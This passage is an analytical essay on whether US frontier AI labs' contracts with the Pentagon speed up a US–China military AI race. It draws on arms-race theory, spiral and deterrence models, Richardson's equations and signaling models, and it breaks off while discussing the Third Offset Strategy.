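# Whether frontier AI labs' defense work accelerates a US–China military AI race

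## What frontier labs do for the US military, and what the acceleration claim says

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Until 2024, most of these companies forbade or avoided military use of their models. By 2026, the Pentagon (the US defense department, officially called the Department of War since 2025) was running frontier models on its classified networks, and American forces had used this kind of AI in war, most visibly in Iran.

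China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are rebuilding themselves around AI, a program the PLA calls intelligentization. It follows earlier drives for mechanization (engines and armor) and informatization (computers and networks). Critics of the American labs argue that their defense work speeds up the Chinese program, and with it a military AI race between the two countries. This argument draws on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Some who disagree think the PLA is following its own plan and would be doing the same things anyway. Others think Beijing worries far more about American limits on chip sales, or about the power of civilian models, than about any Pentagon contract.

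### From prohibition to classified networks

AI companies were at first cautious about military work, partly because of Google's experience. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's software to analyze drone video, and chief executive Sundar Pichai eventually promised that Google would not develop AI for weapons. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, recounts this and reports that Meta and OpenAI also barred military use of their models at first. OpenAI removed the ban from its usage policy in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense work, and Anthropic partnered with Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, to offer those agencies its Claude models.

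A month later OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so the models could help detect, assess and respond to hostile aircraft in real time.

Hays found that this work was still mostly small projects and trials, and one AI executive admitted that most AI products were not very useful to the military or to anyone else. But the labs had enormous costs to cover, and defense contracts bring in money for years.

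The sums grew in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI a contract each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that each contract could pay up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question. The Pentagon did not say which missions the workflows would serve. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini.

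On January 12, 2026, the Pentagon publicized an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese study of American military AI, describes several of them. Agent Network covers campaign planning and battle management, Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence quickly into new capabilities, and Ender's Foundry deals with simulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the push for speed in an order quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He wrote that military AI would be "a race" and "therefore speed wins", and added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

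On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms to put frontier AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes both companies that train models and companies that sell chips, databases and computing capacity. Anthropic was not among them because the Pentagon had excluded it after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

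ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. The portal had drawn 1.3 million users in its first five months, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports more than 2 million in a single week of September. The Pentagon's AI office, which oversees much of this work, became the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new name does not mark a technical milestone. The office also removed most of its officials' names from its website.

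In the most recent step, the Pentagon set deadlines on November 30, 2026 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the milestones, none of which involves a frontier lab. A larger American drone fleet may well alarm Beijing. That would not by itself be evidence about what OpenAI or Google has done, though people often conflate the drone buildup with the labs' work.

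### What the work consists of

Much of the labs' work for the military is office work. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil helps with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, gives filling out travel forms as an example. The models there are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Hays found similar uses in 2024, when staff were using AI to label, collect and sort data, and saw possible uses in searching classified files and defending government networks.

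The labs' work on the classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, comes closer to fighting. The best evidence about it is more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept, an investigative news outlet, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the classified networks. All four contracts also provide for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other, so the labs do more than sell licenses. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed,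 reads the records as showing engineers working in lockstep with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. She may be right, but many of the pages are heavily redacted, and the records don't show how much of the effort goes to targeting and how much to logistics.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI disputes that its final contract asks for one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the request in an expanded version of the contract, and a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicating that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI says the text was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then told The Intercept hours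 later to disregard the confirmation.

Soldiers and analysts on classified systems often use a lab's model through another company's software. The lab trains the model, a cloud company hosts it on a network with the required security level, and an integrator, typically Palantir, connects it to the military's data and decides where in a task to use it. The most important product of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which takes its name from the project that Google employees protested against. The Pentagon uses it for command and control, for a common picture of the battlefield and for combining intelligence from many sources. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers and ranks information, including possible targets, for commanders who make the decisions. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude was used in the American capture of Venezuela's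 president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

Under this arrangement, a lab can truthfully describe its product as a general-purpose assistant even when an integrator has placed it one step away from a target list. Outsiders, including Chinese intelligence officers, will find it hard to tell from a contract announcement whether the model will serve as a general assistant or support targeting.

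### Whether this is an arms race

Journalists and officials use "arms race" loosely. Scholars mostly do not, and the best-known objection to the phrase comes from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under it, two or more countries are in an arms race when

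- their military spending grows at abnormal rates at the same time,
- the pressure of military competition between them causes the growth, and not domestic forces,
- their foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other, and
- their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, possibly as high as 20 or 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China might meet the arms race criteria of interdependence and comparability, but argued that military AI did not meet the spending criterion. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion.

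Scharre repeated the point to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, with the share now at about 1 percent: "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." On this view, the two countries are competing to adopt AI. Chinese and American labs are perhaps six to twelve months apart. If the US military is five or even ten years behind the frontier in using what the labs produce, a one-year lead gives it no advantage, and whichever military first learns how to use the technology will be ahead.

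The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 suggests that the 1 percent figure is out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had $225.9 million in the current year. That alone would be 3.6 percent of the total. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for a broader category, "next generation technology and autonomy", or nearly 7 percent. Growth on that scale is well above Wallace's threshold.

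These numbers don't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, they are requests. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the total depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure separate from the yearly spending bills, and most of the autonomy money is in that part, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Second, the money is mainly for drones. The four lab contracts of 2025 total at most $800 million. Spread over two years, the term of OpenAI's contract, that is about 0.04 percent of the Pentagon's annual budget, so if Wallace's kind of race is now beginning, the labs' contracts are a very small part of it.

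Still, spending is a poor measure of what the Pentagon gets from a frontier lab. Private investors and paying customers paid to train these models, and the military buys access for a tiny fraction of that cost. Counting battleships worked as a measure of a naval arms race because a navy paid for every ship. Scharre's own account of the contest also makes the labs' work look more important. If what matters is how fast a military learns to use AI, then a portal with two million weekly users and company engineers building prototypes with Pentagon staff could shorten the lag.

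Scharre does not think the absence of an arms race makes the competition safe, either. In the 2021 article, Scharre argues that "security dilemma" is a better description, using Robert Jervis's 1978 definition, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Making another state less safe is not always bad, since it may deter an attack, but it becomes a problem when that state responds. Scharre mainly fears a contest in speed, in which each military automates more of its decisions because it expects the other to do so, and both end up with less control over a war than they wanted. This can happen even if AI accounts for only 1 percent of a military's budget.

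### The claim in five links

The acceleration claim, then, does not need an arms race in Wallace's sense. It needs an action-reaction pattern, in which one side's military effort causes a change in the other's that would not otherwise have come. Taken apart, the claim has five links:

1. The labs' work makes US forces stronger than they would otherwise be.
2. Beijing notices.
3. Beijing attributes intent: it concludes that the United States is arming against China.
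4. Beijing does more with military AI than it would have done, or does it sooner.
5. Agreed limits on military AI become harder to reach.

There is little public evidence on how much the labs' work strengthens the US military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says troops who use Maven like the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's models. His comparison doesn't show how much either lab's models help, and he is not a neutral judge, since his department was fighting Anthropic in court. Another official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not yet run agents or access an inbox. This is one person's account of an unclassified portal, but it is consistent with Scharre's description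 of a military that is years behind.

The easiest part of the acceleration claim to accept is that Beijing notices these contracts. The Pentagon announces them in press releases, and the Fudan University study, published within six weeks of the May agreements, goes through the eight firms, the security grades of the networks and the contract terms in detail. But the claim also requires Chinese planners to give the contracts weight among everything else they watch.

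It is much less certain what Chinese analysts would infer about American intent. They could see a bureaucracy buying the same chatbots as every bank, or they could as easily see the world's most capable AI companies integrated into American targeting. The more alarming reading is hard to rule out because, as Scharre told Rodriguez, a country can count a rival's aircraft and tanks but can't look at its algorithm and tell how good it is. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development, including civilian development, by warning against "unilateral disarmament". Anyone in Beijing who already suspected that American AI is a weapons program could cite that statement as evidence.

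The acceleration claim depends mostly on the step from there to Chinese action, which could take two forms that require different evidence. The PLA might build something it would otherwise never have built, or it might build in 2028 what it had already planned for 2032. A critic who says "accelerates" is committed only to the second.

Agreement on limits, such as those on autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, could become harder to reach even if Chinese spending never changed, because a government that distrusts the other side's companies may decline to sign. Beijing could also react to American strength that does not exist, if it believes the press releases. The five links therefore do not form a strict chain, and the claim can hold even if the link about real American strength fails. But it requires some Chinese response, whether in the PLA's programs or in negotiations.

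One version of the claim requires all of the first four links to hold. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole sequence about a 41 percent chance.

### Accelerates, compared with what

The acceleration claim is that the US–China military AI race is moving faster than it would if the labs had stayed out of defense work. Suppose the PLA doubles its spending on decision-support systems by 2030. If it would have done so anyway, because of lessons from the war in Ukraine or a plan made years earlier, then the labs didn't accelerate that spending, even if the race is real and their contracts are large. Evidence that both militaries are moving fast therefore doesn't support the claim, though people on both sides of the argument often present it as if it did.

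The answer also depends on who abstains. Events in 2026 came close to testing the case of a single company. Anthropic's models were deeply embedded in classified work when the Pentagon cut the company off, and Michael conceded that relying on one supplier had been a mistake. Roughly half a year later, he told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the Maven portion had moved months before. One lab's refusal therefore disrupted the Pentagon's work somewhat but, as far as outsiders can tell, caused little lasting loss of capability. This supports a lab's argument that "if we don't, a competitor will."

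But the Pentagon could replace Anthropic only because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to step in. If all of them had kept their 2023 policies, the military would have had to rely on models that anyone can download, whatever models its traditional contractors could train, and older software like the software Project Maven used in 2018. It would probably have got some of the same results, but later and less well. This is the relevant comparison for the labs as a group, and no event has tested it.

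It is unclear whether the labs could have refused. In October 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. If Washington would have compelled the labs to take part, their willingness affected the terms and timing of the work more than whether it happened, and they are responsible for accelerating it only by the number of months they would have resisted.

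## Two models of arms competition: spiral and deterrence

People who disagree about the labs' defense work often agree on what the labs are doing but disagree about how a rival government responds when the United States arms. Political scientists were debating that question long before AI. Robert Jervis, whose definition of the security dilemma Scharre borrows, set out two opposing answers in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarizes them.

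### How each model explains a conflict

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better, but the rival gets frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first government decides that it was too gentle and makes stronger threats. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so the remedy in this model is conciliation.

In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to calm a rival, but the rival concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival mistakes the warning for a bluff and goes too far. The model's remedy is to stand firm from the beginning.

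Neither model fits every rival. According to the MIT handout, firmness works better when the rival is strong, is an aggressor and knows it, and could use what is at stake to take more later. China is strong, and a lead in AI plausibly builds on itself, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether China's leaders want more than they say they want. A lab's withdrawal from defense work is also only loosely comparable to appeasement. If the lab left because of its own policies, it would not be yielding to a Chinese demand, so Beijing would have less reason to conclude that pressure works.

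In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) bases his advice on whether a rival state is greedy or insecure. If China is greedy, the usual prescription is to deter it by strengthening US military advantages, making US resolve plain and trying to weaken China economically and politically. If China is insecure, the United States will still want stronger deterrent forces, but those forces may frighten Beijing. The United States then has to arm without making China less secure, while convincing Beijing that it wants only security, and sometimes every option is bad.

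The same essay in Foreign Affairs warns against sorting states too rigidly into these two types. A Chinese government could want to take Taiwan and also fear for its own survival. If so, the labs' work might both discourage an invasion and speed up the PLA's AI programs. The deterrence model is mainly about whether a rival attacks or makes demands, while the acceleration claim is about whether it arms, so a person can consistently believe that the contracts make war less likely and speed up the race.

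Other course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and separate these from "tragic" spirals, which come from security competition itself and don't require anyone to make a mistake. A clearer account of a lab's work could help if Chinese planners misread a logistics tool as a targeting tool, but more openness might not help at all if they understand the tool correctly and worry about what a future American president could do with it.

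### Offense, defense and general-purpose models

The security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the difference with two variables that together give four possible worlds. The first, the offense-defense balance, is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second, offense-defense differentiation, is whether the weapons that protect a state also let it attack.

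| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can often all be secure |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history fell in the upper right, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the upper left. Its leaders saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures and believed attackers had a big advantage. They acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

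The offense-defense balance covers two things. The first, which matters most for arms races, is how many dollars of defense it takes to offset a dollar spent on attack. If it takes less than a dollar, each side can answer the other's increase with a smaller one, and the race subsides. The second, which matters most in a crisis, is whether a state with its existing forces does better to strike first or to wait.

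General-purpose models are hard to score on either. In a war over Taiwan, for example, software that finds targets in sensor data should help the defender, because an invader's ships are exposed while crossing open water. But the same software can find missile launchers on the Chinese mainland, and a country that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to fire them early. AI could therefore favor defense in a long competition and still reward whoever shoots first in a crisis. Confident judgments about whether a technology favors defense have proved unreliable before. Jervis recounts that after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defense, but further study cast doubt on that conclusion.

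Differentiation, or whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, is easier to assess, and labs' military work does poorly on it. The clearest defensive weapons in Jervis's article are forts and fixed guns, which can't move into enemy territory, whereas a language model can be used anywhere the military has a network. Even a system built for defense can support an attack. OpenAI's project with Anduril looks about as defensive as a lab's military work can, since its purpose is to help stop hostile drones, but an army that can shoot down drones can advance under that protection. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield.

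Commercial use should make the labs' defense work somewhat less alarming to rival governments. Governments watch for actions that a state content with its position would have no reason to take, and Jervis notes that a rival's new railroads or ports cause more alarm if they have no commercial value. By this test, a chatbot that fills out travel forms should cause little alarm, because large companies buy similar tools. A model altered for classified work so that it rarely refuses is harder to explain by civilian use, so the disputed "minimal refusal rates" wording in OpenAI's contract matters more than the contract's price.

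When weapons look alike, a rival can still learn something from how much a state spends on them. Spending is weaker evidence for frontier models, because private investors paid for most of the capability. A Chinese analyst therefore can't infer much from either the type of product the Pentagon is buying or how much it spends. This puts general-purpose models in the upper row of the table, though which column they belong in is still open.

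The more China would lose by waiting, the faster it has to respond to ambiguous evidence. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. If a one-year lead in AI could decide a war, Beijing has to react before it knows what the labs are doing. But Scharre argues that militaries take many years to absorb the technology, which would give Beijing time to find out.

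### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed an action-reaction process as two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Let x be the level of American military AI and y the level of Chinese military AI. Then dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The other terms are:

- k is how strongly the United States responds to China's level, and l is how strongly China responds to the American one.
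- a and b are fatigue: the cost and effort that hold a side back more as its own level rises.
- g and h are whatever pushes each side to arm regardless of the other's level, such as ambition, old grievances, domestic interests or a supply of useful technology.

Richardson did not specify what x and y measure. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, considers this both a strength and a weakness, because people could apply the equations in many settings but had to add an interpretation before they could estimate or test them. Here x and y are the two countries' scores on an imaginary index of military AI capability. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

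Suppose a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 2. The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Since the parameters are symmetric, x = y, so 0.3x − 0.5x + 2 = 0 and both levels settle at 10.

Now suppose the labs' work raises g from 2 to 2.5. The new resting points are

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) = (1.25 + 0.6) / 0.16 ≈ 11.6

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl) = (1 + 0.75) / 0.16 ≈ 10.9

China's own drive to arm has not changed, but its arms level has risen by about 0.9 because China responds to the American level. The American level has risen by 1.6, and the United States ends up only 0.6 ahead.

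If l = 0, China does not respond to the United States, and y stays at h/b = 4. The same increase in g then raises x from 6.4 to 7.4, and the United States keeps the whole gain. In an intermediate case, with l = 0.1, the increase in g raises y only from about 5.5 to 5.7.

Much of the dispute over the labs concerns three of these terms. People who think the Pentagon would have got the same results from other suppliers are claiming that the labs' work doesn't raise g. Those who think the PLA ignores the contracts are claiming that l is close to zero, at least for this kind of American effort, and those who point to China's own long-standing plans are claiming that h is large.

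The last two claims are different, though people often treat them as the same. In these equations, each unit added to g raises China's resting level by l / (ab − kl), which does not depend on h. China could have an enormous program of its own and still add to it because of what American labs do. A skeptic who says the labs don't matter has to show that l is small, and evidence of Chinese ambition alone doesn't show that.

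An observer can make the opposite mistake when h is large. If h rises to 2.5 and g stays at 2, China settles at 11.6 and the United States at 10.9. Both militaries have grown, just as they did when the push came from the American side, and statistical tests of arms-race models have to distinguish the two cases.

Each example so far has settled down because ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. With k = l = 0.6, kl is 0.36 and ab is only 0.25, so both levels grow without limit, which is a spiral in the strongest sense. Jervis thought Richardson's theory was a good fit for the years before 1914, when defense budgets reacted sharply to increases on the other side. The acceleration claim doesn't require a runaway race, since it is also true in the milder example, where y goes from 10 to 10.9 and stops.

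The equations also describe how long a reaction takes. If one unit of time is a year, China's level rises by only about 0.05 in the first year after g goes up, and takes nearly five years to make half of its eventual 0.9 rise. A Chinese reaction to contracts signed in 2025 could therefore be too small to see in 2026, and a large increase within months of those contracts would more likely have some other cause.

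### What a contract reveals about intent

Richardson's equations leave out beliefs. China's arms level responds directly to America's, as if Chinese planners could measure American arms and had no view about what they were for. In practice, the planners have to guess American intentions from American actions.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The same logic applies to alarming acts. An act reveals intent only if peaceful and aggressive states differ in how likely they are to do it.

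Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the United States is aggressive. An aggressive United States would sign contracts with frontier labs with probability 0.95, and a peaceful one with probability 0.8, since almost any great power would want the best available software. After seeing the contracts, the analyst should put the probability of an aggressive United States at

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54.

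The contracts are therefore weak evidence. Eight firms signed the Pentagon's agreements in May 2026, and an analyst who wrongly counted them as eight independent signals, each with these probabilities, would end up near 0.80. The signals are not independent because one procurement policy produced all eight agreements.

With the same numbers, the absence of contracts would be much more informative than their presence. An aggressive United States would go without them with probability 0.05, and even a peaceful one would do so with probability only 0.2. If there were no contracts, the analyst's estimate that the United States is aggressive should therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

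Whether a move from 0.5 to 0.54 matters depends on how close Beijing is to changing its policy. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a model that Kydd published in 2005, in which each of two states chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. In the paper's version, a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only it defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if only the other defects. A hostile state would rather exploit the other's cooperation than return it, so in a single round it always defects. With these payoffs, a benign state should cooperate in a single round only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be benign, even if it expects every benign state to cooperate.

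Our Chinese analyst started exactly at that threshold, so the contracts end cooperation even though they are weak evidence and only lower trust to 0.46. If the analyst had started out 90 percent sure that America was aggressive, the contracts would have raised this to about 91 percent and left the decision unchanged. People who say that Beijing already assumes the worst are implying that the contracts no longer matter as signals, though they might still matter for the military capability they add.

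In Kydd's 2005 model, benign states can find a first step toward cooperation of the right size, however little the two sides trust each other. The step has to be important enough that a hostile state would rather exploit it than pretend to be friendly, and small enough that a benign state will risk it. Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory experiment. Medium-sized first steps worked best, but the effect was much weaker than the model predicted. Pairs of benign players still often ended up competing, and low initial trust did more damage than the model predicts. Laboratory subjects aren't governments, but the result should lower expectations for any single gesture between Washington and Beijing.

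States can also make mistakes that have little to do with intent. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what each side believes the other believes. The labs' work could give rise to all three. Chinese analysts can see that a contract exists, but much of its content is redacted or classified. American officials know how much of the work is paperwork, may assume that Beijing knows this too, and may then take any Chinese reaction as proof of ambition.

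### Whose intent, when the seller is a company

Both models are about states, but a defense contract is between a state and a frontier lab, which have different motives. The Pentagon's wish to buy good software is weak evidence about American foreign policy, because a Pentagon with peaceful aims would want it too. The lab's decision to sell may be even weaker evidence, since the lab has commercial reasons to sell.

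Beijing does learn that the US military can draw on the best private models in the country, and knowing about that capability may be enough to cause alarm. As Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a government that trusts the current American president has to consider what the next one could do with the same tools. OpenAI's executives may sincerely want their models to protect soldiers from drones, but the labs' good intentions offer little reassurance because the labs won't decide whether the United States goes to war.

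For the same reason, a company's refusal to do military work is a poor way to reassure a foreign government. Suppose a lab's decision depends on its founders and staff, so that it would turn down military work with probability 0.2 whether the United States is peaceful or aggressive. Then a refusal doesn't change the Chinese analyst's estimate of how likely the United States is to be aggressive.

The Pentagon's reaction to a refusal could reveal more. An observer in Beijing might conclude from Anthropic's exclusion that Washington won't accept limits on how it uses AI. But a peaceful government might also refuse to let a supplier set rules for its army, so the exclusion is a modest signal too.

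For a refusal to reassure anyone, the labs would have to abstain together, so that the Pentagon lost something it could not easily replace. The abstention would have to last, and Washington would have to tolerate it. Beijing would also have to be able to check that the military was not running the same models through an integrator. If all that happened, the reassuring act would be the government's decision to leave the labs alone. Emil Michael's threats against uncooperative labs make that look unlikely.

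### The deterrence view and the spiral theorist's reply

When OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership in December 2024, they described an accelerating race with China and warned that if the United States "cedes ground," it could lose the technological edge behind its national security. Hegseth ("speed wins") and the Pentagon AI officer who warned against "unilateral disarmament" expressed the same view.

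There is a serious argument behind these slogans. If China will build military AI anyway, an American lab that abstains gives up an advantage and gets nothing for it. In the worked example, this is the case where l = 0 and the United States keeps its whole gain. If Chinese leaders would attack Taiwan once they thought they could win, that advantage may help deter them. Restraint would also be slow to reverse, because a military needs years to learn to use AI well. And people who worry about spirals have made terrible mistakes. Jervis describes how the British treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War.

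But proponents of the deterrence view rarely mention that deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives. Jervis (1982) explains in *Deterrence and Perception* that it can fail when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely it is to be carried out. Since outsiders can't judge an algorithm by looking at it, a model on a classified network deters only to the extent that the Pentagon shows what it can do, in war or in public statements. The same display would alarm an insecure rival. If Beijing ignores the labs' contracts, they don't provoke it, but they also don't deter it until the tools change what American forces can visibly do.

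A spiral theorist would also object to how American officials reason about their own motives. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Acheson agreed. Jervis uses the exchange to show that if officials assume only an aggressor could object to American arms, they will treat any objection as proof of aggression and conclude that they should arm more.

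The MIT handout gives a psychological explanation for this. Policymakers tend to believe that circumstances forced them to act toughly, and they assume the other side knows it, so they see its reaction as unprovoked malice. Someone who says "We have to race because China is racing" is describing a forced move, and a PLA officer could say the same about the United States just as sincerely.

This reply is a strong objection to the assumption that Chinese arming proves Chinese greed. It doesn't establish that China is merely insecure or that the labs' contracts in particular caused anything. A spiral theorist still needs evidence that l is above zero for this kind of American effort, meaning that Chinese planners changed a program, a budget or a deadline because of it.

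### What Beijing would do if the labs withdrew

Suppose all the leading American labs ended their military work, Washington let them, and the Pentagon found no good substitute.

The spiral model predicts that the PLA would slow the projects it had started or sped up in response to American ones, and that Beijing would find limits on military AI easier to accept. These changes would be slow. In the worked example, lowering g from 2.5 back to 2 returns China's level from 10.9 to 10, and half of that fall takes nearly five years. The changes would also depend on Beijing believing that the withdrawal was real, and the laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that it would.

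The deterrence model predicts that Beijing would treat the withdrawal as an opening. It would press harder over Taiwan and hold out for more in arms talks, having already received a concession without giving anything in return. The PLA would keep up its pace or speed up to overtake the United States. Richardson's equations take l to be positive, but it would be negative if China armed more because America had become weaker.

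If the PLA's programs continued as before, that would be evidence against the spiral model but would not fully confirm the deterrence model. It would be equally consistent with China waiting for an advantage and with China following its own plan regardless of what OpenAI does. To tell these apart, an observer would have to look at Beijing's behavior toward Taiwan and in negotiations as well as at its weapons.

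No such withdrawal has happened, so the evidence has to come from what the PLA has done since the labs began working for the Pentagon and the reasons its planners give.

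## The case that lab contracts speed up China's military AI

The PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades. It learns what works in combat mainly by studying other countries' wars, above all America's, and its researchers publish much of what they conclude. Critics of the labs can therefore make a strong case that a company that gives American forces the best AI available also gives the PLA something new to match or defeat, earlier than the PLA would otherwise have faced it.

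### Who makes the argument, and who objects for other reasons

Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, described the mechanism in an essay for the Hoover Institution around 2019. Like Scharre, she points out that each military has to guess how good the other's AI is. She warns of "overreaction to and overestimation of competitors’ advances, spurring further investments". She finds "arms race" an inadequate term for a technology with so many uses, but thinks the competition could come to resemble one, with both sides compromising on safety.

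Kania was writing about governments and armed forces, years before the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and its rivals, so applying the argument to the labs takes one more step. Chinese engineers can test the public versions of American models and learn roughly how good they are, but they can't see what the Pentagon does with them on classified networks. A Chinese planner would find it much harder to hope that a model at the top of the public rankings is mediocre than to hope the same of an ordinary contractor's software. A cautious planner would assume that American officers have the best version and know how to use it, and would ask for money on that basis. If the labs had kept their bans on military work, the same planner would have had a weaker case for funding and perhaps a later deadline.

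Many people who oppose the labs' defense work do so for other reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power, argues that talk of a US–China race is used to win favors for the industry, to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications" and to sell unproven technology. Her objection would stand even if the PLA ignored every contract. It is also in tension with the claim that the contracts speed up China's military AI, because technology that doesn't work should give Beijing less to respond to, unless Beijing believes it works.

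According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the company's refusal to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither refusal depends on a view about how China will react. Counting every critic of military AI as a supporter of the claim that lab contracts speed up China's military AI would therefore overestimate how many people hold it.

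### The Third Offset Strategy

The best precedent is the PLA's response to the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014. An offset is a technology that makes up for a rival's strengths. The first was nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth, precision strike and the networks that connect sensors to weapons. The third was to come from learning systems, human-machine teams, and autonomous weapons hardened against cyberattack. Kania argues that China's reaction to the strategy "shaped" the PLA's priorities under Xi Jinping.

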